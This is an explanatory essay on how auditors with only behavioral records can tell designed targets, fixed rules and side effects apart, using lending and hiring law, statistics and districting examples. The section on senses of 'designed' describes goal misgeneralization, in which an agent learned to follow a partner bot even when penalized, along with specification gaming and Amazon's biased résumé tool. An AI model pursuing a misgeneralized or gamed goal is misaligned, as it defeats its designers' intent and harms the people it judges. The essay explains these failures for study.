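# Telling Designed Optimization from Emergent Optimization Using Only Behavioral Records

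## The question and the records an auditor has

Automated systems now decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, whose résumé reaches a recruiter and what price a shopper sees. People outside the company that runs such a system often have to judge it by what it did. They may have only a behavioral record, which is a log or summary of the system's inputs and outputs, and no access to its code, its internal states or its makers' plans. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a procedure for investigating AI incidents, gives a standard example of such an outsider: an external regulator who arrives after an incident.

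An auditor wants to know whether the system pursues a target, follows a fixed rule or produces a side effect. A target is a quantity that the system picks its outputs to raise, lower or hold steady. A fixed rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs that stays the same whatever the outputs bring about. A side effect is a regular pattern that is neither a target nor written into a rule. If there is a target, the auditor also wants to know where it came from. The optimization is designed if the makers specified the target, and emergent if learning, selection or interaction produced a steady push that nobody specified.

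### Three lenders, one record

An automated lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B. B's approval rate is 70 percent of A's, low enough to fail the four-fifths rule that US regulators use as a first screen for hiring tests. At least three quite different systems could have produced these totals.

One machine steers loans away from group B. In its pool, 600 people from each group qualify for a loan with a credit score of 660 or more. The machine approves all 600 from group A but stops at 420 from group B, because it works to keep B's approvals down. If 700 qualified applicants had come from B, it would still have stopped at 420.

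Another machine approves only people with a score of 660 or more. In its pool, 600 people from group A and 420 from group B meet that threshold. The machine never reads an applicant's group, and later loan outcomes would not change its decisions.

Another model's makers trained it on old loans to pick the applicants most likely to repay. It does not use the applicant's group as an input either, but it does use others, such as the default rate among former students of the applicant's college, that happen to put B at a disadvantage. The model's target is repayment, and the gap between the groups is a side effect.

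Under both the cutoff and the repayment model, the gap is a case of disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse outcome for one group under a practice that does not mention the group. "Target", "rule" and "side effect" work better as rival explanations of the gap than as categories of machine. For example, if the lender freezes the repayment model after training, it becomes a fixed rule in form, though no person wrote it. Somebody may also have set the cutoff at 660 because they liked its effect on group B.

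Real lenders mix the types. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, describes "knockout rules" that until June 2023 automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. It also describes a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people. Until September 2017, the scorecard included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state alleged made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points. Until 2018, human underwriters could also override the score. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates to July 10, 2025. The state's central charge was that Earnest had failed to guard against unequal outcomes, not that it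 had sought them. State investigators had also read internal chats and written policies, which gave them much more information than a behavioral record would have.

### Four senses of "designed"

People who call a result designed or emergent may be referring to any of four things, which can differ in practice: what the makers wanted, the objective they gave the training process, the target the finished system pursues, and the effects that nobody pursued.

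Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use an existing distinction between an ideal objective (what the designers want), a design objective (the formula they use to build the system) and a revealed objective (whatever best describes what happens). Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw another distinction that matters to an auditor, between the objective a system's behavior appears to serve and the objective, if any, that the system uses internally to choose among outputs. They remark that even a brick arguably has an apparent objective, though only the trivial one of behaving as it does.

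*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but the training rewarded resemblance to people Amazon had already hired. The model therefore copied the gender imbalance of past hiring and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is hard to say whether this result was designed, because nobody appears to have wanted it, yet it followed directly from the training objective the engineers chose.

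An agent can also learn the wrong target when the formula is right. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated agent that was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, but never for following another agent. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. While the expert was present, an agent seeking the right order and an agent following its partner would have left much the same log. Like the lender's auditor with her totals, an auditor with only that log would have had little basis for telling which target the agent had learned.

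This second failure is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses it alongside *specification gaming*, in which the formula itself does not match what the designers wanted.

Finally, a thing can have a designer but no target of its own. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Similarly, someone may have carefully chosen the cutoff lender's threshold of 660 for the loan book, but the machine that applies it has no target.

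### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Aggregate totals rank lowest among these records. In the lending case, they are four numbers: 600 approved and 400 refused, 420 approved and 580 refused. Under some laws, the public gets only about this much information. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* lists New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly check of automated hiring tools for disparate impact and publication of a summary.

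Case-by-case logs have a row for each applicant. The Massachusetts settlement requires Earnest to keep a fairly good one, with the inputs to each application, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, the price, and the later repayment history. An auditor can use a log like this to test the cutoff hypothesis, since every refused applicant with a score of 700 counts against it. But an auditor can't check the effect of a variable that the log leaves out. Reporters at The Markup found that US lenders were more likely to refuse people of color than White applicants with similar finances, but Marketplace (2021) reported that the public data did not allow them to control for credit scores.

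The disparity an auditor measures depends on which columns the records include. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on nearly nine million US applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White ones. The raw gap in the study's regressions was 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points when the researchers controlled for the recommendations of government underwriting software, which is not allowed to use race or neighborhood, and to 2 points when they added credit scores, debts, loan size and other details. They argue that risk factors still missing from the data explain part of the remaining gap. If lenders had simply followed the software's recommendations, the gap would have been about 9 points, so a race-blind process can produce a disparity as large as the one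 in lenders' actual decisions. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also found that disparities shrank with expanded records, but they judged the remainder economically meaningful.

Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to query a system on inputs of one's own choosing and observe the outputs, and nothing further. With this access, the auditor of the lender no longer has to wait for the right applicant and could submit one file twice, with a different college the second time. Usage of the term varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* applies "black-box" to anyone who has only inputs, outputs and visible behavior, and counts the serving logs of a deployed system as "grey-box" material.

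The auditor gets still stronger evidence by intervening on the surroundings, which means changing the conditions the system works in and watching how its outputs respond. For example, she might arrange for 100 more well-qualified people from B to apply and see whether approvals stay at 420.

The highest level of access lets an auditor inspect the system's inside. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes white-box access, which covers a model's parameters and intermediate computations, from outside-the-box access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. The two kinds of access provide evidence about different senses of "designed". Parameters are evidence about what the finished system pursues. A single frank memo may be better evidence of what the makers wanted than all the parameters, and Cen and Alur list developers' intentions among the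 blind spots of black-box audits.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties can often only send queries to the most advanced models, and their access depends on the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behavior that controlled tests miss, so no single party has a complete view.

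### Policies, rewards and discounting

Several methods for inferring targets use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is the complete description of what a system does in each situation, with probabilities where its behavior varies. It can be as short as the cutoff lender's, which fits on one line, or as long as the repayment model's, which would fill an enormous table. *Learning human preferences*, an essay on what one can infer about an agent from different levels of access, treats the policy as a map that predicts the agent's output in any circumstances, and calls access partial when it covers only some of them. A log gives partial access. For example, if nobody from B with a score above 800 applied, the log doesn't show what the lender would have done with such a person.

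A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions to represent the goals an observer attributes to the system. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. For the repayment lender, the reward might be 100 for each year's interest, −1,000 for a default, and 0 for a refusal.

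The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more, so the total is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. For example, a lender might choose between a loan that pays 100 now and 100 in each of the next two years, and a fee of 200 now. At γ = 0.9, the loan is worth 100 + 90 + 81 = 271, so the lender prefers it. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 100 + 50 + 25 = 175, so the lender takes the fee. Two lenders with the same reward function can therefore make different choices because their discount factors differ.

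### Likelihood ratios

Most methods for inferring a target from a record compare how well rival hypotheses predict that record. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations if one hypothesis is true divided by their probability if the other is true. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's principle that observations support the hypothesis under which they are more probable, and that the ratio measures the strength of that support.

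Suppose the auditor obtains ten files, drawn at random from applicants in group B who scored above 660, and finds seven approvals and three refusals. If the lender applies a cutoff, each applicant has a 95 percent chance of approval, assuming 5 percent are refused for other reasons, such as a failed identity check. If the lender steers, the chance is 70 percent, since the steering machine approves 420 of 600. Each refusal is therefore 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as probable under steering as under a cutoff, and each approval is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.737 times as probable. Multiplying the ratios for all ten files gives 6³ × 0.737⁷, or about 25, in favor of steering. The statistician Richard Royall counts a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and one above 32 as strong.

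The figure of 25 is the factor by which the files should raise the auditor's odds that the lender steers, not the probability that it does. If she began by thinking steering a hundred times less likely than a cutoff, she should now think it four times less likely. The ratio also depends on how strongly the lender is assumed to steer. If it steers more gently and approves 90 percent of good applicants from B, the same ten files give a ratio of only about 5.5. "The lender steers" is a composite hypothesis because it covers both versions and everything between. Hacking's principle gives a direct answer only for hypotheses that specify a definite probability.

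An auditor who keeps opening files in the hope of pushing the ratio past 25 still has some protection against false alarms. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) cites a result by Herbert Robbins which implies that, if the cutoff hypothesis is correct, the chance of the ratio ever exceeding 25 is at most one in 25.

The totals alone cannot distinguish the three machines. All three predict 600 and 420 exactly, so the ratio between any two of them is 1, and further totals that all three predict equally well would leave it at 1. Statisticians would call the explanation not identifiable, because unlimited data of that kind would not single it out.

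### The views

Disparate-impact law rests on the view that a large enough difference in outcomes needs a justification, whatever anyone intended. People who use neutral baselines count a result as evidence of a target only to the extent that a process without that target would rarely produce it. A third school treats a system as having a goal when assuming that goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the target itself. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The argument against all attempts to infer goals from behavior is that any behavior fits many different goals, so no record, however long, can establish which one a system has.

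## Judging by outcomes: disparate-impact statistics

An auditor who cannot tell a target from a side effect can still ask whether the result is acceptable. US law has allowed people to sue on that basis since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power company in North Carolina. Until 1965, the company let Black employees at one plant work only in its labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act banned job discrimination, the company began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma, for jobs outside the labor department. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

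The trial court found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court let that finding stand but ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs. White employees hired before the diploma rule, for example, had kept working and earning promotions without a diploma. The justices held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as at motives.

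### The case for judging effects

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, a guide from the advocacy group National Women's Law Center, describes its three steps. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a significant difference between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because it predicts who will perform well. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying a different practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm to the group.

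If the same steps applied to the three lenders, nobody would have to settle which machine has a target. The owner of the steering machine would have no business reason for stopping at 420. The owner of the cutoff machine would have to show that a score of 660 predicts repayment, and could still lose if a cutoff of 640 kept loan losses as low and turned away fewer people from B. The repayment model would probably pass the test of business need, but its owner might have to drop the college default rate if the model predicted about as well without it.

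Not having to prove intent is a large advantage for outsiders. An auditor can count approvals but can't observe intent. Under the doctrine, she has to show only the counts and their link to a practice, and the company, which has the code and the memos, must then explain the practice. A pointless requirement keeps a qualified applicant out of a job whether or not anyone wanted her to fail it.

The argument gets stronger when a company trains a model instead of writing rules, because there may be no intent to find. Nobody at Amazon appears to have wanted its résumé tool to mark down women. If only intended harm counted, a company would be responsible for fewer of its effects as it left more decisions to training. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program similarly worries that lawsuits over intent may miss human policies that are well-meant and look neutral, but whose effects go back to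 a history of deliberate discrimination.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments but not private companies, is narrower. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral law that burdens one race more than another violates the guarantee only if the challenger can show that the law had a discriminatory purpose.

The standard definition of discriminatory purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam ahead of every non-veteran, and more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the state's dental examiners. The preference moved her to sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a veteran with a lower score. The legislators must have known that their law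 would disadvantage women, but the Court held that knowing was not enough. A discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

The steering lender acts because of the gap between A and B, while the repayment model's makers, if they know about the gap, act in spite of it. One test is whether the decision would change if the effect disappeared. If half of all veterans had been women, a legislature that wanted to reward military service would presumably have passed the same law. If the college default rate stopped putting B at a disadvantage, the repayment lender would still use it for as long as it predicted defaults, while the steering lender would look for something else that produced the gap.

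The Court relied partly on outcomes in the Massachusetts case. The preference held back many men who had never served, as well as women, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep women out. The justices accepted that such a predictable effect can support an inference that lawmakers wanted it, but they called that inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof." Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have required the state to show that sex had played no part, because the result was so lopsided and foreseeable.

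### How large a gap, and how surprising

Both camps first need to measure the disparity. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 to govern hiring tests. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the lending case, the ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, so the lender fails the rule.

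The usual alternative is a z-score, which expresses the gap as a multiple of its standard deviation, the typical size of the gaps that would arise by chance if everyone had the same probability of approval. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the approval rate for everyone together, then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

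Here *p* is 1,020/2,000 = 0.51, the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.49 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0224, and *z* is 0.18/0.0224 ≈ 8.0. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a quadrillion tries.

The ratio measures how big a gap is and the z-score measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, so the two can disagree. If a lender approves 6 of 10 applicants from A and 4 of 10 from B, the ratio is 0.67 and the lender fails the four-fifths rule. But *z* is only about 0.9, and a fair process would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. If another lender approves 60 percent of 100,000 applicants from A and 59 percent of 100,000 from B, it passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.98, yet *z* is about 4.6. Chance explains that one-point gap very poorly, though many people would think the gap too small to matter. The Guidelines let agencies discount a large gap based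 on small numbers and act on a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant.

The four-fifths ratio also depends on whether you count approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98 percent of group A and 96 percent of group B has an approval ratio of 0.98, but it refuses people from B twice as often. An auditor who cares about wrongful refusals would see a serious disparity even though the approval ratio is close to 1.

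Courts began using the language of standard deviations in the 1970s. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The Supreme Court remarked that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and actual number of Black hires would cast doubt on the idea that hiring was race-blind. Chance produces a deviation of two or more in either direction about 5 percent of the time, and of three or more about 0.3 percent of the time. The Court didn't choose between these quite different standards, though lawyers have often treated the phrase as a threshold.

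*Hazelwood* also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Over two school years, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of the teachers in the city and county of St. Louis together, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62, with a standard deviation of √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or about 7.3. The district fell about 6.5 standard deviations short. But the city was trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black, and the district argued that the city's recruitment distorted the comparison. Without the city, the share was 5.7 percent, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was only about 1.7 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labor market to use.

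A z-score of 8 therefore rejects only the hypothesis that every applicant had the same chance of approval, and none of the three lenders works that way. The cutoff machine would produce a *z* of 8 every time it was given a pool with those credit scores. The z-score is good evidence that something systematic caused the gap, but it doesn't indicate whether that cause was a target.

### What to hold constant

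An auditor with case-by-case logs can try to narrow the explanations with regression, which estimates the gap that remains between applicants who are alike in other recorded respects. In its simplest form, the model is

approval = *a* + *b* × (group B) + *c* × (score of 660 or more) + error,

where each item in parentheses is 1 if it is true of the applicant and 0 if not. The coefficient *b* is the difference that group membership still makes once the model has taken the score into account. For the cutoff lender, *b* is 0, because the score explains every decision. For the steering lender, whose two pools have the same scores, *b* stays at −0.18, the whole raw gap. This one added column separates two machines that the totals could not.

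A regression can give misleading results if the auditor leaves out a factor that legitimately affects the decision. Much of the dispute over mortgage data is about such omissions, as the shrinking gap in Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo's study showed. But the Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) that a regression can help prove discrimination even if it does not include every measurable factor.

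Adding controls can also hide discrimination if the added variable itself reflects the discrimination. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each group are equally likely to repay, but a biased loan officer marks 400 people from A and 580 from B as "high risk". The lender refuses everyone with that mark and approves everyone else, so it approves 600 from A and 420 from B, as before. A regression without the mark shows a gap of 18 points. A regression that controls for the mark shows no gap, because applicants with the same mark always get the same answer, even though the officer's bias caused the difference in marks between the groups.

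The choice of controls depends on what the auditor wants to learn. To test whether the lender's final step treats A and B alike, she should control for everything that step takes into account, including the officer's mark. If she wants to know whether the whole process disadvantages B without good reason, she should control only for factors that the lender's business needs can justify. The same choice arises in the mortgage study, which controls for the recommendations of race-blind software. That control suits a question about loan officers' own behavior, but an auditor concerned with effects would want to examine the software too.

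Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a compromise. The analyst estimates each person's risk from all the available data, then controls for that estimate alone. A variable counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision-maker legitimately cares about. In the example of the biased officer, the mark would not count, since it doesn't predict repayment. But the method needs a trustworthy measure of the outcome, and a lender's log shows repayment only for the people who got loans.

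### Totals that reverse

The best-known case of misleading raw totals is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. About 8,400 men and 4,300 women applied, and the university admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, a gap of around 10 standard deviations. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible. They found few that admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and slightly more that admitted significantly fewer men than expected.

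The figures for the six largest departments, which textbooks often reprint, make the pattern easy to see.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

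Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. Just over half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7 percent of the women. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, with each department's total applications and its admission rates for men and women unchanged, about 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women would have been admitted.

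Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between groups in the combined data can shrink, vanish or reverse when one splits the data by a third variable. The four-fifths ratio for the six departments together is 0.68, clearly below the 0.8 threshold, although most of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men.

Splitting the data can also hide bias. At Berkeley, applicants chose their own departments, so splitting the data by department showed how the committees treated them. Bickel and his colleagues traced the imbalance to earlier stages of education and socialization, which led women toward crowded fields with fewer places. But if a lender's website sent applicants from B to a loan product with tougher terms, a split by product would show equal treatment within each product and conceal what the website did, much as the officer's mark concealed his bias.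 Both cases could produce the same numbers, so an auditor has to know how people came to be in each category before she can tell whether to rely on the combined table or the split one.

### Comparing those who were approved

Auditors who lack good data on applicants sometimes look at outcomes among the people who were approved. The economist Gary Becker suggested the reasoning behind this outcome test. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A, the B borrowers it approves should be unusually safe and repay more often than its A borrowers. If B's borrowers instead repay less often, the test suggests that the lender has been lenient with them. The test is attractive because it seems to avoid the problem of missing controls, since whatever the lender knew about an applicant should be reflected in the repayment rate.

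The outcome test is flawed because it compares average repayment rates, whereas a lender's standard determines only which applicants are barely approved. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) analyze this flaw in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 70 percent chance of repaying, regardless of group. If approved applicants' chances are spread evenly between 70 and 100 percent in group A and between 70 and 85 percent in group B, the average repayment rates will be 85 percent for A and 77.5 percent for B. An auditor who trusted the outcome test would conclude that the lender favors B, even though it applies the same cutoff to everyone.

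The same test can miss real discrimination. If the lender raised the cutoff for B alone to 75 percent, B's borrowers would repay 80 percent of the time. That is less often than A's, so the test would still indicate favoritism toward B. Raising B's cutoff further wouldn't correct the mistake, because nobody in B has a better than 85 percent chance of repaying.

The outcome test would also miss the steering lender from the original example, which was built to keep B's approvals down, but for a different reason. Once the lender has approved enough people from B, it refuses other qualified applicants from B without requiring a higher score. If the 420 who get loans are typical of the 600 who qualify, and qualified applicants in A and B are equally likely to repay, the approved borrowers in both groups will repay at the same rate.

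Simoiu and her co-authors proposed a threshold test that estimates the standard applied to each group from both approval rates and success rates. They tried it on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, where the decision was whether to search a car and success meant finding contraband, and concluded that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. The test does better because it uses more of the record, but it must assume a general shape for how risk varies within each group, and two rates per group cannot confirm that assumption.

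All these methods use decisions a system has already made. An auditor can avoid some of the methods' problems by sending paired applications that are identical except for the applicant's group, but she is then intervening and no longer just reading a record.

### The federal government's turn toward intent

Since 2025, the US government has moved from treating an unjustified disparity as a wrong toward treating it only as a clue to intentional discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule removing disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The old text had barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, and had similarly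 limited some employment practices and the choice of sites for facilities (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The department skipped the usual public comment period.

By July 2026, the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments had done the same, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). None of them discarded the statistics. The Labor Department, for example, still expects recipients to keep racial and ethnic data. Unequal outcomes once supported claims of unintended harm, and the department's rule permits their use to help prove the more serious accusation of intentional discrimination.

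Agencies could not remove the doctrine from Title VII, because Congress had put it in the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the doctrine was constitutional as the commission applied it. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026), the office concluded that it was not. It considered disparate impact only an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from a 2009 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. It said employers should be liable only if the circumstances support a strong inference of intent, a standard it borrowed from the Supreme Court's 2026 voting-rights decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

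The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for group totals have a reason to manage those totals by making decisions by race, since nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. Its leading example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others. In the lending case, the worry is that the law would turn the ratio from a side effect of a neutral cutoff into a target, and the lender would start steering to keep it above 0.80.

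To prevent this, the office would tighten each step of the Title VII test. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office would presume this of aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. She would also have to identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking costs into account. The office describes her burden as ruling out competing explanations for the practice.

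This rule has some logic as a way to infer intent. Suppose an employer who wants a gap would refuse a costless alternative nine times in ten, while an indifferent employer would refuse it one time in ten, out of inertia. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of intent. If the alternative is expensive, and the indifferent employer would refuse it eight times in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the refusal is almost no evidence of intent.

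But someone who has only a record would find it very hard to meet the requirement to rule out other explanations. She could never meet it with the lending totals alone, because they fit all three machines. With a full log, she might succeed against the steering lender. If the office's reading applied to loans, the cutoff lender would almost certainly win, and so would the repayment lender unless someone could show that a less harmful model predicted just as well at no extra cost. The people those lenders refuse would then have no claim, however large the gap.

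Lending law has gone further. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau now holds, for the first time in nearly fifty years, that the act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on July 21.

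### The critics' reply, and what has not changed

Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reprints the summary of a response to the Office of Legal Counsel by two law professors, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, that the office misdescribes the standard of proof, and that it offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. NWLC also says that a disparity alone was never enough for liability, since an employer can always defend a practice that its business needs. It adds that *Callais* concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment.

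The critics seem right that the Office of Legal Counsel overstates what the doctrine demands. A worker who proves only that a practice causes a gap has not yet won, but she has shifted the burden to the employer. Defending a hiring test can be expensive, so the incentive that worries the office does not depend on her winning. New Haven is an awkward example for both sides. The city acted on race because of the exam results, but it lost in the Supreme Court in 2009 because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Existing law therefore already forbids much of the behavior the office fears. The office replies that the pressure on employers exists all the same. How many employers give in to it is an empirical question that one fire department's case can't settle.

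The opinion does not change the text of Title VII. It can guide the executive branch but does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, according to National Law Review. State and local agencies can still enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. Title VI is different because the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* had already limited private suits under it to claims of intentional discrimination.

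The office found the Uniform Guidelines' requirements for validating tests unlawful, and by October 2026 the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would end the four-fifths rule's official standing as a screen for hiring tests, though private plaintiffs could still use the same calculation in court.

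As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the office's reading of Title VII. The lending rule faces at least two lawsuits. Fair-housing groups and two analytics companies filed one in the District of Columbia (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig consider it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

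The Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether plaintiffs must show a disparity to prove intent. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse their school district of designing a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students to four selective schools, at the expense of Asian Americans. The policy is a lottery, and students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter it. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students' share of those admitted was no smaller than their share of applicants.

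The parents object that, under such a test, a government could set a racial target, hit it exactly, and never have to answer questions about its intent. Their point holds for automated systems too. A lender that adjusted its approvals until it approved 51 percent of each group would have a four-fifths ratio of 1.0 and a z-score of 0, even though it was pursuing a target defined by group.

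## Comparing a result with what a neutral process would produce

A neutral baseline is the spread of results expected from a process that deals with the same people under the same rules but lacks the suspected target. It is a more realistic comparison than the equal chances used to calculate a z-score. If such a process would almost never produce the result, that suggests somebody aimed for it, although selection can also produce extreme results that nobody chose.

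Researchers have taken this method furthest with electoral maps. In many US states, politicians draw the congressional districts and can gerrymander them, or draw the lines to favor their own side. The usual technique is to pack the other party's voters into a few districts that it wins by huge margins and to spread the rest too thinly to win anywhere. Outsiders can usually see everything except the mapmaker's motive. The finished map, the votes in each precinct (the smallest area for which officials report results), and much of the law on districts are public, so a computer can draw thousands of other maps that the state could have adopted.

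### Florida without a partisan mapmaker

Florida's presidential vote in 2000 was practically a tie. Yet the Republican legislature drew 25 new congressional districts in 2002, and George W. Bush's voters outnumbered Al Gore's in 17 of them. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, Chen and Rodden (2013) estimated how large the Republican lead in districts would have been if nobody had tried to help either party.

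Their program starts with each of Florida's 6,045 precincts as its own district. It picks a district at random, merges it with the bordering district whose center is nearest, and repeats until 25 districts remain. It then moves precincts from larger districts to smaller neighbors until every population is within 5 percent of the average. The program never uses votes or race. A second version merges each district with a random neighbor instead of the nearest one, which allows more sprawling shapes. The researchers ran each version 25 times for each size of legislature they studied, and counted the districts Bush would have carried.

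The compact maps gave Republicans an average of 61 percent of the 25 seats, ranging from 56 to 68 percent. The sprawling maps gave them 63.5 percent, so the preference for compact shapes had not caused the lead. Chen and Rodden traced it to where people live. Gore won more than 80 percent of the vote in almost 800 precincts, while Bush did so in only 80. A district that grows outward from downtown Miami fills up with Democrats, who win it with far more votes than they need. Democrats in smaller cities and college towns often end up in districts where the surrounding Republicans outvote them. A sizable Republican lead in Florida can therefore be a side effect of geography.

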